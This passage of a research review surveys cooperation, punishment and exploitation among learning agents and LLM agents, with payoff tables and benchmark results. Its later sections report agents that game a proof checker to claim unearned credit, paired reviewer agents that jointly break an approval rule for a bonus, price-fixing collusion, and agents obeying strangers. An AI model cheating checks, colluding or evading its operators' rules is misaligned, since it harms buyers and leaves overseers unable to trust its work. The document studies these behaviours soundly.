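The agent starts with the kind policy and keeps a running total of how much it loses when its partner doesn't act as a cooperative partner would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for K steps, then returns to the kind policy. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gets 4 points against a cooperator, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If the partner can defect m times before the punishment starts, it gains m points compared with mutual cooperation, then loses 2 points in each step of punishment, so K must be more than m/2 to make defecting unprofitable.

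The table shows average points with a partner trained by PPO, a standard RL algorithm. In the switching column, both agents were learning at the same time.

| Game | Two PPO agents, total | Always-kind agent, PPO partner | Switching agent and PPO partner, total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.7, 3.7 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2.9, 3.8 | 7.98 | 8 |
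| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 4.9, 8.5 | 16.8 | 20 |

The PPO agent exploited the always-kind agent in both dilemmas. In the traveler's dilemma, the always-kind agent also failed to raise the total payoff. The PPO agent learned to cooperate almost completely with the switching agent in two of the three games.

Switching was less helpful in a two-player version of Cleanup. The always-kind agent and its PPO partner collected about 18 points between them, compared with 16 for the switching agent and its partner and 14 for two PPO agents. These differences are within the margin of error. The switching agent seemed to get its partner to clean somewhat more, but it punished the partner by knocking it out for five rounds, during which it couldn't clean.

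### Training agents to punish or to give

Agents can also learn when to impose a separate penalty. In Tang and colleagues' method, each agent first trains a network to predict which of another player's actions would hurt the agent most. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a random guess would, and more harmful actions bring larger fines. If earlier fines didn't reduce a player's defection, the agent fines that player less often.

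The ability to recognise defection mattered most. In a game where two players collect coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player, groups with a network trained to recognise defection earned 24.6 points and groups with an untrained one earned almost nothing. When the agents always punished defections instead of adjusting the probability of punishment, their scores against each other hardly changed. The adjustment keeps an agent from wasting points on punishing a player who never responds.

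That saving creates a loophole, because the chance of a fine falls towards zero if a player always defects. A learner that looked far enough ahead might keep defecting through the early fines to escape later ones.

The method also avoids the question of who will give up points to punish, because a formula decides when to fine and how much, instead of the agent's learned policy. With five players who can each put 1 point into a pool that triples, a defector saves 0.4 points, and fines from the other four deter it if each is above 0.1. But this assumes that all four run the formula. An owner who cared only about their own agent's score could switch it off and leave the fining to the others. When Tang and colleagues let ordinary learners choose when to punish, most of the learners didn't learn to do it effectively.

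In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) use gifts instead. Their agent gives part of its reward to players whose actions help it more than it expected, and nothing to those whose actions help it less. This limits how much an unfriendly partner can take. However, by the formula, a partner who is certain to help should also receive nothing, because its help doesn't exceed what the agent expected. The largest gift goes to a player who was expected to do harm and helped instead. This could be one reason the agents in the researchers' prisoner's dilemma calculations came to cooperate more than half the time but not always.

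### When one program controls every player

An LLM can also write a policy as a computer program instead of choosing each move itself. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for ten-player Cleanup and Gathering. After each test, the model received feedback and revised its code, three times in all. In one version of the experiment, the feedback was only the average reward per player. In the other, it also included measures such as how equally the players shared the rewards and how long the apples lasted.

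The table shows the group's total reward per time step, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Cleanup, reward only | Cleanup, all measures | Gathering, reward only | Gathering, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 4.58 | 4.59 |

A simple learning algorithm scored −0.16 in Cleanup and 0.77 in Gathering. Gallego's explanation for the gain in Cleanup is that a low reward alone doesn't show whether there was too little cleaning or too much. If the apples run out early, there are too few cleaners, and if the rewards are very unequal, there may be too many. There were only three runs, and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

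In the follow-up study described earlier, Gallego had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign this process, including the prompts and the feedback. When the goal was to help the worst-off player, that player's score rose from below −80 to about 290 with Gemini as the programmer. The group's total score was only 1 per cent lower than when the goal was to raise that total.

These solutions are impressive, but they solve a different problem, because having one program control every player removes the conflict of interest. A rota based on each player's number and the clock, like the ones Opus introduced, works well if everyone follows it. A selfish player with its own program could skip its turn to clean and keep picking apples, and the rota alone includes no response to this. To test cooperation between players with conflicting interests, different programmers would have to write the programs for different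 players, with each programmer rewarded only for its own player's score.

### Does an agent trained to be kind survive selfish partners?

Developers may prefer to train agents directly on moral principles. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues did this in 2024 with several reward functions, some utilitarian (based on the total good) and some deontological (based on rules). *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead calculates the best choices for a selfish agent and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices.

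How well an agent's moral principle protects it from exploitation depends on which action the principle favors when a partner defects. If the agent's reward is the sum of both players' points, cooperating always earns it more, so a partner that always defects can exploit it in every round. The generous agents in Trust-and-Split had this kind of reward and did badly for the same reason.

The second study's moral agent follows the economic model *homo moralis*. It gives a weight κ to what it would earn if everybody acted as it does, and 1 − κ to what it expects to earn. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the first amount by 1 point and lowers the second by 1, so the agent cooperates whenever κ is above 1/2, even if it is sure its partner will defect. When the partner moves first, the agent can respond to what the partner did. But the training data are based on one fixed set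 of beliefs about partners, so the model gets no practice in revising its beliefs about a partner.

A rule can offer more protection. Suppose the agent loses more than 1 point of reward for defecting, but only if its partner cooperated in the previous round. An agent that otherwise cares only about the current round would then copy its partner's previous move. This is tit-for-tat, so it gives the same protection against a constant defector and, unless the rule also allows for forgiveness, has the same difficulty with accidental defections.

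Backmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for selfish agents to exploit. One would expect this from principles that ignore the partner's behaviour. *MoralReason* raises a further doubt about Tennant and colleagues' trained model, which applied its principles in games it was not trained on. Those games were so similar to the training games, and the training so long, that the model may have learned little beyond how to play games of that type.

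## Do these skills carry over to unfamiliar partners and open-ended tasks?

In most of the experiments so far, each agent received a payoff table or a few rules, chose among named actions and played the same game throughout. An agent that does well in such an experiment may have learned little beyond that game. To look for broader skill, some researchers test agents in scenarios and with partners that the agents' developers never saw. Others give agents a long task, such as running a market or proving theorems, and watch how they treat each other.

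### The Concordia Contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around the model, such as its memory and prompts. Agents described in words what they wanted to do, and a program called the game master decided what happened. There were five environments:

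- In the reality show, contestants alternate between talking and playing the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt.
- In the pub game, friends want to meet but prefer different pubs, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In the haggling game, merchants bargain over prices.
- In the labour dispute, wages rise for everyone if enough workers strike, but anyone who keeps working earns a wage in the meantime.
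- In the state formation game, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers satisfied.

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the agents in 14 scenarios the teams hadn't seen, with different settings, partners and numbers of players. The best agents went on to play each other.

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and the organisers' players the minority. This tested whether a group of such agents could keep cooperating and withstand newcomers who didn't cooperate. In visitor mode, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others cooperated and then fit in with them.

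A calculation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8 shows why both resident and visitor modes are needed. Suppose five players meet in pairs. In resident mode, four use the strategy being tested and the fifth always defects. In visitor mode, one uses the strategy being tested and the other four play grim trigger. The table shows expected total points.

| Strategy being tested | Each resident | The defector among them | A lone visitor |
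|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Always defect | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Grim trigger | 34 | 28 | 40 |

Unconditional cooperation does as well as possible in visitor mode, but in resident mode it lets the defector earn twice as much as everyone else. Constant defection is safe from exploitation but earns little in either mode.

The contest agents scored 0.426 on average, where 0 is the lowest score possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. Average scores varied a lot between scenarios, with one close to 0.9. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent, and most did about the same or worse.

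The overall average is hard to interpret. CoopEval's scale ran from universal defection to universal cooperation, but the top of the scale used for this average may be a score that no group of cooperators could reach. If points in the prisoner's dilemma were rescaled so that a player's lowest possible score became 0 and the highest became 1, two defectors would score 0.33 each and two cooperators only 0.67 each.

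Before the contest, the organisers tagged each environment with the skills they thought it would require. Five tags each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill separating the best agents from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which includes enforcing norms.

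With only five environments, however, it's hard to separate a skill from the games that require it. The persuasion tag applies to every environment except haggling, and the tag for discouraging antisocial behaviour applies only to the reality show and the labour dispute. Agents may have found those two games hard for other reasons, such as the arithmetic that both require.

Several participants said that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfit the public scenarios, which would be direct evidence of poor transfer. But the public scenarios used cooperative partners, while some of the hidden ones included uncooperative partners, so the hidden scenarios were probably harder as well as less familiar.

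### Newer models and what they tell their partners

Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce relevant text. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in the second half of 2025, along with 50 people. Its 24 games are in four levels: two-player games played once, repeated games, group dilemmas, and games with hidden information, such as Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Each model played against every type of opponent in the pool, including tit-for-tat and constant defection, in 50 games with messages and 50 without.

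The benchmark scores actions and results by fixed rules. It also uses Claude Opus 4.5 to score the reasons players give for their moves, and an LLM to label the messages they send, which are scored too. Scoring reasons and messages could reveal an agent that cooperates for several rounds while planning to exploit its partner later. The table shows average scores out of 100 in the games with hidden information.

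| Player | Actions and results | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

The three models in the middle of the table, which reason at length before answering, scored best on reasoning but poorly on messages. Xie and colleagues describe them as overthinking and undercommunicating. They had this weakness at every level, although it was smaller in the simpler games. It matters in any game where a player has to convince a partner that a threat or promise is serious, because the partner can't see the player's reasoning.

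Xie and colleagues conclude, less convincingly, that people are much more consistent than models across the three scores. In Kuhn poker, people's scores ranged only from 68 to 72, while GPT-5.1's ranged from 76 to 90. But in the table above, people's scores are 7 points apart, compared with about 2 points for both GPT-5.1 and Claude. Claude also judged games it played in, though Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held with a different judge.

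M3-Bench gives agents a wide range of partners but mostly well-known games. Its results therefore show that newer models handle varied opponents well, but they don't show how those models would manage in a situation they had to work out for themselves, as the Concordia agents had to.

### A market in which agents can enforce their trades

Ng and Shen (2026) moved further from payoff tables by building a market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Each of the 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents produces one of three goods. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumes. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore earns 6 − 2 = 4 points. An agent can also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Each agent has seven to nine trading partners, can talk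 in private or in public, and sees how past trades with each partner went. Ng and Shen tell the agents in their prompts that they have no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own points.

The researchers ran this market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. After every 50 rounds they added programmed traders that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the ordinary agents' average points in the first 50 rounds, before any cheaters were added, and over the whole run.

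| Rule added to the market | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds | Compared with talk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 | +29% |
| Choosing trading partners | 339 | 1,352 | +12% |
| Regulator with automatic fines | 318 | 1,288 | +7% |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 | −9% |
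| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 206 | 852 | −30% |
| Voluntary punishment | 189 | 685 | −43% |

Self-interested agents traded successfully even with talk alone, and their earnings fell only 11 per cent between the first and last quarters of the run. They played repeatedly with known partners, so they could protect themselves by avoiding anyone who had cheated them. Agents in CoopEval's one-shot games had no such protection.

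Mediation worked well in both studies. Using the mediator is free, and neither trader can cheat if both hand their trade over to it. Contracts did much worse in the market than in CoopEval, where the players adopted a single contract for the whole game. In the market, two agents had to negotiate and sign a new contract for each trade. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk, and broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due.

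Voluntary punishment, which let any agent anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another, came last. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone. In the first 50 rounds, with no programmed cheats to punish, agents were already earning 2.6 points a round less than with talk alone. If punishment caused all of this loss, each agent must have spent an average of about 0.65 points a round punishing other ordinary agents, since every point spent destroys 4 in total. Otherwise, the option to punish must have disrupted trade in some other way.

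Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with LLM agents instructed to damage it. In the most harmful of the six prompt versions they tried, the attackers mentioned real trades that others could check and added uncheckable claims about motives. An attacker might tell an agent that its partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. Together with a flood of tempting offers, these messages reduced the ordinary agents' earnings by 13 per cent. The gossip systems described earlier have the same weakness, because agents can lie about intentions even when the record of actions is true.

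Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. The first version of the attack raised earnings by 14 per cent, about as much as the most harmful version lowered them. Ng and Shen suggest that clumsy saboteurs added useful trade, but with single runs, chance could have produced both the rise and the fall. Chance could also account for most of the gaps between the top six rules, though probably not for the poor results of punishment and complaints.

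### Cheating and protest among 100 agents

The option to punish helped little in the market. Agents in a Google DeepMind study, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, had no such option, and some seem to have wanted one. The paper appeared on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express, and this account of it relies on press reports.

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 71 mathematical statements to prove, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library of accepted proofs. Each problem closed as soon as an automatic checker accepted a proof. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that false proofs would earn no credit.

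After about an hour, when the agents had properly solved 37 problems, one of them found a way to get worthless proofs past the checker. The library published these like any other accepted proof, so other agents could copy the method. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted "proofs" of all 34 remaining problems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of how the agents responded:

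- 9 per cent cheated without hesitation.
- 5 per cent refused at first and then cheated.
- 24 per cent refused and raised the alarm.
- 62 per cent never noticed.

Almost two thirds of the agents that knew about the cheating opposed it. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, reported the fault, proposed repairs and asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit. One announced a boycott and stopped working. According to Clark, some of the agents that gave in and cheated also reported the fault, so the groups were less distinct than the percentages suggest.

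These protests achieved nothing during the run, because the agents could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was reading their complaints. The boycott could not punish the cheats either. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing makes free-riding less profitable, but the cheats here didn't need anyone's contribution, so an honest agent that stopped work only left them with one fewer competitor.

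These protests don't necessarily show that LLM agents are keener to enforce norms than the public goods experiments suggested. Posting a warning requires much less sacrifice than giving up points to fine someone, and most of the protesters asked the organisers to act. Those requests fit the earlier finding that groups of agents readily adopted penalties as long as somebody else was supposed to apply them.

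The agents that changed sides were responding to real incentives. They saw false proofs accepted without penalty, and one of them concluded that the warning in the prompt was a bluff. Honest work on a problem also became worthless as soon as an agent closed it by cheating.

Suppose an honest attempt at one of the hard problems nearly always fails, so it earns about nothing, while a false proof earns 1 credit if nobody catches it. If auditors catch false proofs with probability h, and the organisers then cancel the credit and deduct F more, cheating earns

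1 − h − hF

on average. Deterrence requires F to be above (1 − h)/h. With h = 0.8, cancelling the credit alone would still leave a cheat with 0.2 credits on average, and the additional fine would have to be more than a quarter of a credit. Good auditing without a penalty is therefore not enough when honest work has little chance of success.

The researchers argue for penalties that increase with repeated offences and for rules that the agents help to make. They also argue against cutting off communication, because the channels that spread the cheating also let honest agents discover it. The study doesn't test either proposal. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely, but this is still one case with one model and one task. One of the protesting agents guessed that the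 exercise was a test of its honesty, and others may have behaved well for the same reason without mentioning it.

### Cooperation at the user's expense

The cheats in that experiment helped each other by sharing a method. Cooperation between agents is good for the people they work for only if it serves those people's aims, and the theory of repeated games doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each earns 2 points a round if both keep prices high and 1 if they compete. As before, grim trigger sustains high prices whenever δ is at least 1/2. But if the higher prices take 3 points a round from buyers, the sellers gain 2 between them, and buyers and sellers together are 1 point worse off than under competition.

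*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. Reputation, credible promises and punishment can all sustain collusion, so agents that are better at cooperating may also be more dangerous colluders. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites earlier work in which LLM agents kept prices above the competitive level without communicating.

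Agents can also work together against their instructions. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had pairs of agents check each other's work over a series of ten tasks. The rules told an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing a complete record of it, but the messages were too short to hold one. The agents earned a bonus for judging the work correctly, and most of the work was good, so approving it without the record usually earned the bonus. The article *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that, across ten models, the two agents broke the rule together at some point in 94 per cent of the series and in 66 per cent of all rounds.

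The models came to ignore the rule in different ways. In 90 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to ignore it. GPT-5.6 Luna agents more often followed a partner that had ignored it and received the bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly decided independently to ignore it.

"Collusion" is a strong word for some of this. The operators had set a rule that made it impossible to approve anything. An agent could earn the bonus for approving good work whatever its partner did, so it didn't need a partner's promise or have any reason to fear betrayal. The conflict of interest was with the operators, and two agents can separately decide to ignore a rule without any of the skills that sustain cooperation in a social dilemma.

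Cahyono's follow-up supports this reading. It saved the histories of 45 pairs that had started approving each other's work, 15 for each of three models, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: both approve | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the bonus has ended: both approve | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty with an explanation: both approve | 19% | 82% | 86% |
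| Bonus ends and one agent is new: the old agent approves | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Bonus ends and one agent is new: the new agent approves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bonus ends and both lose their memory: both approve | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that cooperates only in return for its partner's approval should stop when a new partner refuses to approve anything. The old agents still approved most of the time, though GPT and Gemini did so less often than with their former partners. Cahyono concludes that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and that this belief didn't depend on the partner.

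Replacing one agent was not a lasting fix while the bonus continued. GPT pairs containing one old agent went back to approving each other's work within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of new agents. Letting the agents send complete records worked most reliably. When the researchers then planted faulty work, the old agents approved it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had been bending a rule they couldn't satisfy, and once checking became possible, they still did the checking that the rule was meant to ensure.

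Remedies for deliberate collusion, such as price-fixing, are harder to choose. Wiping agents' memories and reshuffling their partners would break up a cartel, but it would also remove the reciprocity that protects honest agents from exploitation. An operator has to decide which agents should be able to build a relationship with each other. A seller and its regular supplier might benefit from one, while an agent and its auditor probably should not have one. Testing agents individually isn't enough to decide this, because a group "does not necessarily have the properties its members have", as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* puts it.

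### What open settings add, and what they cost in control

In a matrix game, agents can see from the record whether a partner cooperated. The DeepMind agents had to read a proof and work out that it proved nothing, and most of them never looked at it. Some long tasks still label the moves, however. Ng and Shen's market included an action called "defect", so agents knew which move was the betrayal, whereas CoopEval had used neutral labels.

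Identities are also less certain outside the laboratory. In the contest, the market and the theorem-proving study, agents could link a name to past behavior. In Shapira et al.'s *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat, files and lasting memory, and found that some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Such agents can't reliably keep promises made on their owners' behalf, because a stranger could persuade them to break those promises.

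Agents may not adjust even when they are told that a partner has changed. In one of Cahyono's tests, GPT-6 Luna agents received a notice that a new agent with no memory of earlier rounds had replaced their partner. They approved its work 73 per cent of the time, the same as without the notice, and never mentioned the change in their explanations. This fits Anthropic's remark that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, but struggle when they must treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

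Agents in open settings may also have to discover the payoffs. According to the DeepMind prompt, cheating would earn nothing, but the checker rewarded it. An agent that tries to maximise its reward has to decide whether to believe the instructions or its own observations. It wouldn't face this choice if the prompt contained an accurate payoff table.

Xie and colleagues defend using simple games because open environments combine so many factors that researchers can't tell why an agent failed. If an agent defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers can check whether it misread its partner, reasoned badly or failed to communicate. If a Concordia agent fails to organise a strike, the cause could also be the game master's ruling or a model that lost track of the story.

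Larger simulations don't necessarily provide more evidence. The 100 theorem-proving agents read the same library and each other's messages, so a single early discovery could change what all of them did. One run with 100 agents is therefore closer to one observation than to 100 when estimating how often such cheating spreads.

Researchers can recover some control by repeating a simplified version many times. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent receives a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution can pass, so the researchers can identify cheating by checking whether the agent's program passes that test. In some experiments, the researchers also plant teammates. But the rules are much clearer than in ordinary work, because the instructions list the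 forbidden shortcuts and tell agents how to report a task that they can't complete honestly.
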